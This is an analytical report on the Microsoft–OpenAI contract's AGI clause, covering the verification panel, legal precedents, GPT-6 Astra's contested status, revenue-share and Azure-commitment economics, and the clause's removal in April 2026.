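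Nothing is public about who would have sat on the panel, its size, who would have chosen its members, the standard of proof, the deadline for a decision or any right of appeal. Ars Technica pointed out on the day of the announcement that the companies had not disclosed the members or the method of selection, and no later announcement from either company gave those details.

Each of these details could have decided a case. Suppose the panel had thought it 60% likely that a system met the definition. It would have ruled for OpenAI if the standard of proof was "more likely than not", but for Microsoft if it had to be highly confident. The method of selecting the panel mattered because many of the people qualified to judge work for AI companies, own shares in them or rely on them for funding. The panel would also have depended on OpenAI for access to the system and its test results, and OpenAI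 would have wanted the panel to find that AGI had arrived.

Without a deadline for the panel's decision, a long review could have been expensive for OpenAI, which reportedly paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If that revenue had been $60 billion a year, Microsoft would have received $1 billion for each month the panel deliberated. Unless the contract backdated the panel's decision, Microsoft would have had a reason to prolong the process by asking for more tests. It is also unknown whether OpenAI could have declared AGI again a month after the panel rejected its claim.

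Under the announced terms, only OpenAI could start the process. Microsoft could not ask the panel to examine a system, and nothing in the post suggests that the panel could act without a declaration. The companies also did not mention any duty for OpenAI to declare AGI once it had built it. The panel was therefore a safeguard only against OpenAI declaring AGI too early, not against it declaring late or never.

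This procedure was mostly reasonable for the two companies. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the main risk was that it would do so too soon. Microsoft had no reason to object to a delay, because it would have kept more rights until OpenAI made a declaration. Still, OpenAI might have preferred to stay silent if, for example, it expected a declaration to bring stricter regulation. A declaration would also have lifted the limit on how much computing Microsoft could use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology. The public might have wanted to know that AGI existed, but it had no part in the procedure.

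The terms also separated a contractual declaration of AGI from public statements by OpenAI's executives. According to Reuters, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", and that people had hardly noticed and the world had not changed much. Neither company treated this as a declaration under the contract. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a much more demanding standard in mind, which was 10% annual growth in the world economy.

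OpenAI's published view of AGI made a formal decision harder. In March 2025 it wrote that it no longer thought of AGI as a sudden moment and now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* contrasts this with the contract the companies signed seven months later. If OpenAI was right, the panel would have had to pick one model from a gradual series, and two competent panels could have picked models released years apart. The contract still needed a date, because the revenue-share agreement and Microsoft's research rights would end on it.

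In a joint statement on 27 February 2026 about OpenAI's new funding and its partnership with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. This is the best public evidence that the October contract defined AGI rather than leaving the panel to apply its own definition. It is weak evidence of what the definition was. The companies were confirming the October terms, so "the same" probably means unchanged since October 2025, and does not show that the 2023 profit test had survived.

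Microsoft and OpenAI had a reason to be explicit. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. Amazon's contract is not public either, so it is unclear whether it had its own definition of AGI or relied on Microsoft's panel. If the tests were separate, OpenAI could have achieved AGI under one contract but not the other.

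### Expert determination and arbitration

Lawyers would probably call the panel a form of expert determination, although the companies did not use that term in their post. In this process, the parties to a contract agree to have a specialist answer a particular question and to accept the answer. Companies often use it after the sale of a business, when an independent accountant settles how much cash and debt the business had on the day of the sale. The expert can usually rely on professional knowledge and make enquiries without holding a hearing.

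Arbitration is closer to a private trial. Each side presents evidence and arguments, and the arbitrators can usually rule on the whole dispute, including questions of law. Under statutes such as the Federal Arbitration Act in the United States, the winner can turn the award into a court judgment, and a court can overturn the award only on narrow grounds.

An expert's authority comes only from the contract. If the losing party ignores the decision, the winner generally has to sue for breach of contract. Courts rarely reopen an expert's answer just because it may be wrong, but they will intervene if the expert acted fraudulently or answered a different question from the one in the contract. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, judges tend to decide legal questions themselves unless the contract clearly assigns those questions to the expert.

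This would have mattered for AGI because much of the argument about it concerns meaning. Whether a system prepares accounts more accurately than a typical accountant is a factual question that a panel could test. But whether "humans" means typical accountants or the best ones, and whether "economically valuable work" includes plumbing, are questions about what the contract means. If the panel was acting only as an expert, the company that lost could have gone to court and argued that the panel had applied the wrong definition.

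The companies could have prevented this by appointing the panel's members as arbitrators or by giving them explicit power to interpret the definition. They could also have written a detailed definition that left little to interpret. It is not public whether they did any of these things, so it is unclear whether the panel's decision would have been final.

### What happened when a milestone went to court

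Other industries have had similar trouble with contracts that depend on uncertain events. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive regular payments but lose their money if a disaster such as a major hurricane occurs. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bonds covered. The industry has since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a specified place.

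Buyers of drug companies face a problem closer to the AGI one, because nobody knows whether an experimental treatment will work. They often use an earn-out, a part of the price that they pay only if the business later reaches agreed milestones. Reuters describes the usual triggers, such as approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a certain date, as "non-debatable".

A dispute over surgical robots shows that contractual milestones can be contested. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health in 2019 for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if its devices won particular FDA clearances and met sales targets. The main robot missed its milestones, and Auris's former shareholders sued, accusing Johnson & Johnson of neglecting it in favour of the company's other plans. In *Fortis Advisors v. Johnson & Johnson* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the company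 had broken its promise to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach the milestones, and awarded the shareholders more than $1 billion.

The parties disagreed about what would count even where the contract named an official body, the FDA, and an official procedure. One milestone depended on a particular type of clearance, but the FDA later required the robot to go through another procedure. The trial judge held that Johnson & Johnson's promise extended to the new procedure. On appeal, the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed with her on this point but upheld most of her decision.

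The main difference from the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement is who controlled the milestone. Johnson & Johnson owned the robot and would have had to pay if it succeeded, so the sellers needed a promise that it would try. OpenAI controlled the declaration and would have gained from it. A promise to try would have added little to that incentive, which may be why the published terms provide for checking OpenAI's claim but don't require OpenAI to make one.

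If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2028, a legal fight as long as the five-year one over the hurricane bonds would have ended in 2033, after Microsoft's licence to the models and products had run out. A court could have awarded money for the lost years, but it could not have restored the period when Microsoft's access to research, or OpenAI's freedom to sell its models elsewhere, would have been most useful.

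### GPT-6 Astra under three tests

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and people disagreed that month about whether it had reached AGI. Part of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published on 3 September by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory.

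OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. The foundation wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. A few days after the release, *AGI has arrived* (2026), an article in the newspaper Expansión, reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, disputed that Astra was AGI.

If the contract's trigger had been a benchmark score, such as 95% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have passed with one set of software and failed with the other. OpenAI and Microsoft would have argued about which result counted. Developers can influence a score by choosing the software around a model and by training it on similar puzzles. Nadella made a related objection in 2025, when he called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to claim an AGI milestone for itself.

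The 2019 definition would probably have given a different answer. Solving puzzles is not economically valuable work, and a score of 99.9% does not show that a system can outperform nurses, electricians or sales managers. Astra clearly fails if "most economically valuable work" includes physical jobs. OpenAI would have had a better case if the phrase covers only work that people can do at a computer. Even then, OpenAI would have needed evidence from a wide range of occupations that Astra could do the work with little supervision, because the contract also required the system to be "highly autonomous".

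The result of the profit test would have depended on which version was in the contract. If OpenAI had to have earned the $100 billion already, a newly released model could not have passed. If Astra only had to be capable of earning it, the panel would have had to judge a business forecast. OpenAI could have pointed to the demand for its models, and Microsoft to the cost of running them and to competitors that were nearly as good. That disagreement is about prices and market share, so AI experts would have had no special advantage in settling it.

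The same model could therefore have been AGI according to a benchmark but not according to the 2019 wording, while its status under the profit test remained unresolved. In September 2026, none of Microsoft's or OpenAI's rights under their agreement depended on whether a model was AGI, because they had removed the AGI trigger in April.

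## What would a verified declaration of AGI have changed?

Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its research rights, and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The exclusivity and research rights are hard to value, but public figures allow a rough estimate of the revenue share.

### The revenue share before April 2026

Neither company has confirmed that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* attributes the rate to unnamed people familiar with the deal. In April 2026, a source told CNBC that the rate had not changed (Quartz, 2026).

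OpenAI had hoped to pay less. During the negotiations, it told some investors that Microsoft's share of its revenue would fall to about 8% by 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to hold a third of OpenAI*. OpenAI would have kept more than $50 billion as a result, and Microsoft would have received a third of the restructured company. In October, Microsoft accepted a stake of about 27% and kept the 20% revenue share. The companies wrote only that the payments would stretch over a longer period, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI could pay more of the money later.

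Microsoft's payments to OpenAI ended in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. Microsoft reportedly paid 20% of its Azure sales of OpenAI's models, and two figures for 2025 support that rate. Stocktwits' *Microsoft’s OpenAI Bet Pays Off With $30B Revenue Windfall In Two Years* puts those sales at $1.5 billion, 20% of which is $300 million. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the technology writer Ed Zitron reported that Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million that year, based on OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified independently. Because the two amounts are so close, the payments on Bing revenue that TechCrunch's source described were probably small, or OpenAI recorded them elsewhere.

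It is unclear whether verification would have stopped Microsoft's payments too, because the companies referred only to "the revenue share agreement". The answer would have mattered little, since 20% of OpenAI's audited 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion is $2.6 billion, more than eight times what Microsoft paid in return.

How much OpenAI paid is less certain. According to the leaked documents in Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, its quarterly payments grew from $77.3 million in the first quarter of 2024 to $411.1 million in the third quarter of 2025. These sums are well below 20% of OpenAI's revenue. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI reportedly had $4.3 billion in revenue, 20% of which is $860 million, but the leaked payment figure is $454.7 million.

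Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft* (2025) reports that the leaked sums are net of Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. Those payments can explain only part of the gap of about $405 million, since they totaled $303 million in all of 2025. Some of OpenAI's revenue may have been exempt from the share, or the leaked documents may be incomplete.

The figures from the trial and Microsoft's filings are more reliable, but they cover more than the revenue share. Quartz reported that the $9.5 billion in Michael Wetter's testimony was Microsoft's total revenue from the relationship. The Information's broader count, cited by GeekWire, also includes sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistants and comes to more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025.

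Microsoft's income from OpenAI then grew quickly. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), it was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026 and $10 billion in the next three months. The quarterly figure was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) pointed out that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licences and Surface devices. Microsoft did not disclose how much of the money was revenue share and how much was payment for cloud services.

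OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 came to $17.2 billion in the audited accounts, probably mostly for cloud services. If the revenue share was $2.6 billion and the total includes it, it made up about 15%. The trigger therefore put at risk a fairly small part of Microsoft's income from OpenAI, but a valuable one, because the revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect, while Azure requires spending on chips, buildings and electricity.

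### What Microsoft would have lost

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's revenue grows from $30 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2030 and that Microsoft is entitled to 20% of all of it. This example leaves out the cap on the total Microsoft can receive, which the companies added only in April 2026.

| Year | OpenAI's revenue | Microsoft's 20% | Microsoft's total since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
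| 2026 | $30 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 2027 | $60 billion | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| 2028 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $38 billion |
| 2029 | $150 billion | $30 billion | $68 billion |
| 2030 | $200 billion | $40 billion | $108 billion |

Microsoft receives $18 billion if the panel verifies AGI at the end of 2027, $68 billion if it does so at the end of 2029, and $108 billion if it has not done so by the end of 2030. Revenue grows so fast that Microsoft receives more in the last year than in the first three combined.

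The invented revenues are reasonable. OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026), so it would need to average $8.1 billion over the other three quarters to reach $30 billion. Sam Altman has said revenue could reach $100 billion by 2027, well above the example's $60 billion.

The reported plan to cut Microsoft's share to 8% provides another check on the example. If the rate had fallen in equal steps from 20% in 2025 to 8% in 2030, OpenAI would have saved about $49 billion on these revenues, close to the figure it reportedly gave investors. The example may even underestimate the payments. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimate that the later cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, which implies about $135 billion in uncapped payments.

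The comparison uses 2030 only as a cut-off. The October post gives no calendar date for the end of the revenue share, though the earlier contract's 2030 date may have stayed in force. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft*, an investment research note, describes the October deal as an extension to 2032, but the companies' post does not include that extension.

The end date affects when OpenAI would have gained most from a declaration. If the revenue share ended in 2030 anyway, the possible saving would have shrunk as that date approached, from $90 billion at the end of 2027 to $40 billion at the end of 2029. With no end date, the saving would have kept growing with OpenAI's revenue.

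### The cost of paying later

A payment is worth less the later it arrives, because the recipient could have invested the money in the meantime. If Microsoft could earn 10% a year, $110 paid in a year's time would be worth $100 today, and a payment t years away would be worth its amount divided by 1.1 to the power t. At that rate, the $108 billion has a present value of $75.7 billion at the start of 2026 if OpenAI pays each year's share at the end of that year.

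The companies have not published the new payment schedule. If OpenAI pays each year's share in three equal instalments, at the end of that year and each of the next two, Microsoft still receives $108 billion in total, but the present value falls by about 9%, to $69 billion. The delay is in effect an interest-free loan to OpenAI, worth $6.7 billion.

Sacra's account is consistent with some delay of this kind. Sacra reports that OpenAI projected more than $13 billion of revenue-share payments in 2026 and 2027, mostly to Microsoft, with part of what it owed pushed into later years. In the example, OpenAI owes $18 billion for those two years. The gap could also mean that OpenAI expected less revenue than the example assumes.

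Deferral makes the effect of verification less clear. With three instalments, OpenAI would have paid only $8 billion of the $18 billion by the end of 2027. On the more natural reading of the agreement, OpenAI might still have had to pay the other $10 billion on schedule if the panel verified AGI at that point, because it owed that money on sales it had already made. But if verification ended the payments themselves, Microsoft would have lost the $10 billion as well, and OpenAI would have had a reason to defer as much as possible before declaring AGI.

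Microsoft's accounts do not show how much revenue share OpenAI has deferred. According to Infobae, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September 2026, up from $6 billion in June. That debt could include revenue share from earlier periods, but it could equally be ordinary cloud bills, which were also growing.

### Why the 27% stake narrowed the conflict

Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported Satya Nadella's testimony that Microsoft earned its financial return from payments for Azure, a profit share and its equity. After the recapitalisation, Microsoft would have recovered part of any lost revenue share through its equity. Each dollar OpenAI no longer had to pay Microsoft would have made OpenAI worth about a dollar more, raising the value of Microsoft's 27% stake by about 27 cents.

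The next table applies this to the example, without discounting or taxes. It assumes that each dollar OpenAI saves adds a dollar to its value.

| When the panel verifies AGI | Revenue share Microsoft receives | Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI's savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | $18 billion | $24.3 billion | $42.3 billion |
| End of 2029 | $68 billion | $10.8 billion | $78.8 billion |
| Not by the end of 2030 | $108 billion | $0 | $108 billion |

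Verification at the end of 2027 therefore costs Microsoft $65.7 billion, about a quarter less than the $90 billion it would lose without its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's other shareholders gain the $65.7 billion. The conflict would have disappeared only if Microsoft had owned all of OpenAI.

The revenue share is cash, while the gain on the stake is a rise in the value of shares that Microsoft could not easily sell. But OpenAI would probably have spent some of its savings on Azure computing, which would have given Microsoft a further return that the table omits.

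Microsoft's stake has since fallen to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae, and Microsoft did not explain the change. With 24%, Microsoft would get back $21.6 billion of the $90 billion instead of $24.3 billion. Whenever OpenAI sells new shares that Microsoft does not buy, Microsoft's percentage falls and it would lose more if the revenue share ended.

Microsoft might welcome verification anyway, because AGI would make its shares in OpenAI far more valuable. To recover $90 billion through a 27% stake, Microsoft would need OpenAI's value to rise by about $333 billion, two-thirds of the $500 billion at which investors valued the company in October 2025. A system that could do most economically valuable work might easily be worth that much.

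But OpenAI could have sold such a system without the panel's verification, so most of the increase would have come anyway. Verification itself would have added the saved payments, the freedom to sell the API on other clouds, and perhaps some publicity. Microsoft would probably still have preferred the panel to verify AGI as late as possible, even if it hoped that OpenAI would build it soon.

### Early and late declarations

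OpenAI had the opposite preference. In the example, a delay of two years from the end of 2027 costs it $50 billion.

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI received 26% of the company in the recapitalisation, so its part of a $90 billion saving would have been about $23 billion. It also holds a warrant that gives it additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Bloomberg did not report how many shares this could be. The nonprofit, which is responsible for making AGI benefit everyone, therefore had a financial reason to want an early finding that AGI had arrived, although the money would have gone to charitable work. According to OpenAI, Altman received no shares in the recapitalisation, so the saving would not have enriched him directly.

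The panel made an early declaration less attractive. If OpenAI had built a borderline system by the end of 2027 and thought the panel had a one in ten chance of accepting it, the expected saving through 2030 from declaring AGI would have been $9 billion, a tenth of the saving if acceptance were certain.

That is still a large sum for filing a claim. The panel could have rejected a weak declaration, but this would have discouraged OpenAI from trying only if a rejection hurt the company. A contract can penalize a failed declaration, for example by making the losing side pay for the review or by banning a new declaration for a year. The companies disclosed no such term, so the main deterrents would have come from outside the contract.

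Microsoft had less room to act on its preference. It could not prevent OpenAI from declaring AGI, and its main option would have been to argue against the claim before the panel. A hostile campaign could also have harmed a company that Microsoft partly owned and that was becoming one of its largest customers.

### OpenAI's reasons to wait

OpenAI's likely reasons for not declaring AGI are inferences from its position, since it has not explained in public how it would have decided.

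A verified declaration could have brought closer regulatory scrutiny of OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the recapitalisation and chose not to oppose it after OpenAI made commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said that OpenAI had accepted a governance structure that puts safety and security first. If independent experts had then confirmed that OpenAI's system outperformed people at most economically valuable work, both officials would have had grounds to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. Legislators who wanted stricter rules or protection for workers could also have cited the finding. Without a formal finding of AGI, OpenAI could argue that its products were useful tools like those before them.

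The effect on the public and on customers is harder to predict. By June 2026 OpenAI faced a general consumer backlash against AI and lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had played a role in shootings and suicides, according to Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*. An official finding that a machine could do most jobs would probably not have reassured people who already worried about theirs. Businesses might have bought more from OpenAI, or they might have waited to see whether governments would restrict the system. OpenAI already had plenty of attention, so the extra publicity would probably have been worth less to it than to a smaller company.

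Investors would have liked the end of the revenue share. The $75.7 billion present value in the example is about 9% of the $852 billion at which they valued OpenAI in March 2026. But that valuation had risen 70% from $500 billion the previous October, so changes in investors' confidence had moved OpenAI's value by far more than the revenue share was worth. If the panel had rejected a declaration, or taken a year to decide, the loss of confidence could easily have reduced OpenAI's value by more than the saving. OpenAI was also preparing to go public and filed confidentially in June. If the trigger had still been in force, OpenAI would have had to describe any pending declaration to buyers, who can sue over misleading statements.

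OpenAI also depended on Microsoft. In a document for prospective investors in its record funding round, it wrote that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*, which cites CNBC. OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. A spokesperson called this a standard legal disclosure and said similar language had been in place for years, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI particularly feared Microsoft. Still, OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025 and needed Microsoft's data centres to serve customers. If Microsoft had considered a declaration opportunistic, it might have been less willing to help when OpenAI needed extra capacity or more time to pay.

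These drawbacks would have mattered most in the early years. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2026, OpenAI would have saved $12 billion in 2027 in the example, about a tenth of the $122 billion it raised in its March 2026 round. That saving would not have justified risking a public rejection and a quarrel with its main supplier over a doubtful system. With verification at the end of 2029, OpenAI would have saved $40 billion the following year. It might also have depended less on Microsoft by then, because it was already buying computing from other companies. Declaring AGI on thin evidence would have been more tempting, and the panel would have mattered more.

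## Does the $250 billion Azure commitment say anything about AGI dates?

The largest sum in the October 2025 agreement did not depend on AGI. In their joint post, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that OpenAI had "contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services". In the same bullet point, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing.

The companies announced no start date, end date or yearly minimum for the Azure purchase. They also attached no AGI condition to it, although they attached one to the revenue share and to Microsoft's research rights in the same post. The contract itself may contain a schedule, and perhaps ways for OpenAI to delay or cancel. The companies call the purchase "incremental", which presumably means on top of what OpenAI had already agreed to buy from Azure, but they don't give that earlier amount.

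### The commitment in Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft's quarterly results give some idea of the schedule. They include "remaining performance obligations", which are contracted sales that Microsoft has not yet counted as revenue. If a hospital signs a three-year cloud contract for $30 million and uses a third of it in the first year, $20 million remains in this backlog.

Microsoft's commercial backlog, which covers business customers, was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. The investment research firm Zacks noted that this excluded OpenAI's $250 billion commitment, announced the day before the results. Three months later Microsoft (2026) reported $625 billion. It then reported $627 billion for March 2026, the last quarter before the April amendment. The September 2026 figure comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct,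 net income up 32 pct* (2026).

| End of quarter | Commercial backlog | Change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $368 billion | |
| September 2025 | $392 billion | +$24 billion |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | +$233 billion |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | +$2 billion |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | +$51 billion |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | −$1 billion |

The $233 billion jump in Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025 is close to OpenAI's commitment but cannot measure it, because other customers were signing and using up contracts in the same months. Microsoft may also have counted less than the full $250 billion. It writes in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), that estimating the backlog can require judgements about the "potential renegotiation of commitments".

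Microsoft (2026) reported on its earnings call of 29 July 2026 that the backlog had grown 84% in a year, or 25% without OpenAI. If all of the $368 billion backlog in June 2025 belonged to other customers, 25% growth would have raised their part to $460 billion a year later, leaving $218 billion, or 32% of the total, for OpenAI. This is a minimum, since OpenAI almost certainly had some contracted purchases in June 2025, and each dollar of them adds $1.25 to the estimate. If it had $50 billion of them, its part of the backlog in June 2026 was about $281 billion, or 41%.

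Microsoft expected to recognise about 30% of its backlog across all customers within twelve months, and gave that backlog a weighted average duration of 2.3 years. If the duration is the average wait until Microsoft counts the revenue, and OpenAI accounts for 32% of the backlog, OpenAI's own average would be about three years if the other customers average two, or about four if they average a year and a half.

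If OpenAI bought the same amount every year, with an average wait of three to four years, it would use up the commitment between mid-2032 and mid-2034. If its purchases grew each year, which is more likely, it would finish sooner. The range is too wide to tie the purchase to the 2030 or 2032 dates elsewhere in the agreement.

### The sum after the April 2026 amendment

In April 2026 the companies dropped the AGI trigger and gave OpenAI more freedom to sell on other clouds. Infobae describes both the April terms and the $250 billion commitment, and reports no change to the sum.

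The backlog figures also rule out a very large cut. Customers other than OpenAI added at most $92 billion in the year to June 2026, which is 25% of $368 billion. Even if they added all of it between April and June, when the total backlog rose by $51 billion, OpenAI's part could have fallen by no more than $41 billion that quarter, and some of that would have been computing OpenAI had already used. This assumes that the other customers' backlog did not shrink earlier in the year, which seems safe for a growing cloud business.

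A smaller reduction could still be hidden in these totals. On the July call, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, attributed all of the quarter's backlog growth to customers outside "frontier model companies", a group that includes OpenAI. So OpenAI probably made no large new commitment in the spring either. The backlog then barely changed between June and September, when OpenAI's use of Azure alone would have reduced it by several billion dollars.

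### How fast OpenAI would have to spend

In its annual report, Microsoft confirms the reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the fiscal year to June 2026, and the $6.0 billion that OpenAI still owed it at the end of that year. Microsoft has to disclose both amounts because its stake makes OpenAI a related party under accounting rules.

The $24.1 billion includes the revenue share, so OpenAI's cloud spending was lower. OpenAI's revenue over those twelve months was about $20 billion if the second quarter of 2026 matched the first, and a 20% share of that is $4 billion. This leaves about $20 billion for cloud services. That estimate fits Hood's statement on the July call that nearly 90% of Microsoft's $214 billion in cloud revenue came from customers outside the frontier model companies. OpenAI and the other frontier model companies therefore accounted for somewhat more than $21 billion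 together.

The next table spreads the $250 billion over three possible periods and compares the result with the $24.1 billion. The last two columns assume that OpenAI's spending starts from $24.1 billion and grows by the same percentage every year until the total reaches $250 billion.

| Period | Even yearly spending | Compared with $24.1 billion | Yearly growth needed | Spending in the last year |
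|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $50 billion | 2.1 times | 25% | $75 billion |
| 7 years | $35.7 billion | 1.5 times | 10% | $47 billion |
| 10 years | $25 billion | 1.04 times | Under 1% | $26 billion |

If OpenAI's cloud spending starts at $20 billion instead, the growth rates are about 32%, 15% and 4%. Azure's revenue grew 41% in the same fiscal year, to more than $100 billion, so none of these rates would be unusual for Microsoft's cloud business. Over ten years, OpenAI could meet its commitment with almost no growth in cloud spending.

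OpenAI is already spending faster than the slower schedules assume. Bishop reported that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the September 2026 quarter, a rate of $40 billion a year. At that rate, with no growth, $250 billion would last six and a quarter years. Part of the $40 billion is revenue share, so the commitment would last somewhat longer.

OpenAI would have to pay more each year if its earlier contracts with Azure were large. If those contracts alone account for $24.1 billion a year and the $250 billion comes on top, OpenAI would have to pay Microsoft about $74 billion a year over five years, $60 billion over seven or $49 billion over ten. Even the last figure is twice what it paid in fiscal 2026. The backlog makes this scenario less likely, because OpenAI would have needed a great deal of older business outstanding, but does not rule it out.

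### Why a company would buy this much computing

A company that expected AGI within a few years would want as much computing as possible before then, to train the decisive models ahead of its competitors, so it would ask for an early schedule. Microsoft's backlog shows little sign of one. In the year to June 2026, the part of the backlog due within twelve months grew by about $55 billion, and the part due later grew by about $250 billion. Even if OpenAI accounted for the whole $55 billion, most of its purchases were still more than a year away.

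This is only modest evidence against an early AGI date, because OpenAI might have wanted the computing capacity sooner than Microsoft could supply it. Microsoft added another gigawatt in the June quarter and still expected to take two years to roughly double its total. OpenAI was also ordering from others, and Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* mentions Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI's combined orders from all suppliers would be better evidence of whether it was in a hurry than its contract with Microsoft alone.

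Ordinary growth explains the purchase at least as well. OpenAI needs computing power each time somebody uses ChatGPT or calls its API. The commitment is about 19 times its 2025 revenue, so OpenAI must have expected to grow a lot, or to keep raising money from investors who expected it to. But a company can grow quickly by selling better chatbots and coding tools. In the illustration used earlier for the revenue share, which doesn't require AGI, OpenAI's sales reach $200 billion in 2030, and $50 billion of Azure services would be a quarter of its revenue.

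Microsoft also had an ordinary reason to want a multi-year commitment. It would have to buy a lot of servers and network equipment to serve OpenAI, and it writes off such equipment over two to six years. Without a contract, Microsoft would carry the cost if OpenAI moved to Oracle or Google after two years.

OpenAI may also have made the commitment in exchange for the freedom to use other clouds. That would explain why the purchase and the right of first refusal share a bullet point, and TechRepublic presented them as an exchange when the companies announced the deal. On this view, the $250 billion reflects what Microsoft could get in a negotiation and has little to do with OpenAI's expectations about AGI.

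The exchange is probably part of the explanation, but $250 billion would be a strange price for a right that Microsoft was sometimes choosing not to use. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to the recapitalisation much more urgently, and it got that in the same agreement. The promise may also have cost OpenAI little. If it expected to spend around $40 billion a year with Microsoft anyway, it mostly gave up the option of spending less in return for permission to spend more elsewhere.

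So the purchase is best read as evidence that OpenAI expected its need for computing to keep growing, and that Microsoft wanted a guarantee before giving OpenAI more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. Even the inference about OpenAI's expectations is uncertain, since a large customer partly owned by its supplier can expect to renegotiate if its plans go wrong.

### Why the missing AGI condition matters

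OpenAI would have owed the same $250 billion whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2040, so a company could agree to the Azure purchase without thinking about AGI at all. In the earlier illustration, by contrast, the date of verification changes Microsoft's receipts from the revenue share by tens of billions of dollars, so a company negotiating over that share had to form at least a vague view of when AGI would come.

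If OpenAI could have cancelled its remaining purchases once the panel verified AGI, the price of that right would have been some evidence of when Microsoft expected AGI, unlike the price of the actual purchase. For example, if OpenAI was buying $50 billion a year and the panel verified AGI after two years, Microsoft would have lost $150 billion of sales. Microsoft would have refused the term or charged heavily for it if it expected that, but could have granted it for almost nothing if it thought AGI was decades away.

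Expectations about AGI could still have affected how attractive the purchase was. If OpenAI expected AGI soon, it might have valued the computing more, because each server could have done more valuable work. It might also have worried that AGI would design better chips and more efficient software, making a long commitment signed in 2025 look expensive by 2030. The first effect would have made the purchase more attractive and the second less so, and it is not clear which is stronger.

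OpenAI's promise to keep buying computing even if AGI was declared protected Microsoft in case it lost its other rights. Microsoft might have wanted this protection because it took the possibility of an early declaration seriously, but it would also have wanted the promise if it thought AGI was far off, because it still had to pay for the data centres.

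## Why was the AGI clause dropped six months later?

On 27 February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said publicly that their contract's treatment of AGI had not changed. Over the next two months they came close to a lawsuit over OpenAI's plan to sell products on Amazon's cloud. On 27 April they announced an amended agreement that removed the AGI condition from their main commercial terms.

### The dispute over Amazon

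The February statement came out on the day OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents.

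OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that collaborations like the one with Amazon "were always contemplated under our agreements". Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, OpenAI would continue to host Frontier on Azure, and the definition of AGI and the process for determining it stayed the same. The revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so Microsoft would receive part of what OpenAI earned through Amazon.

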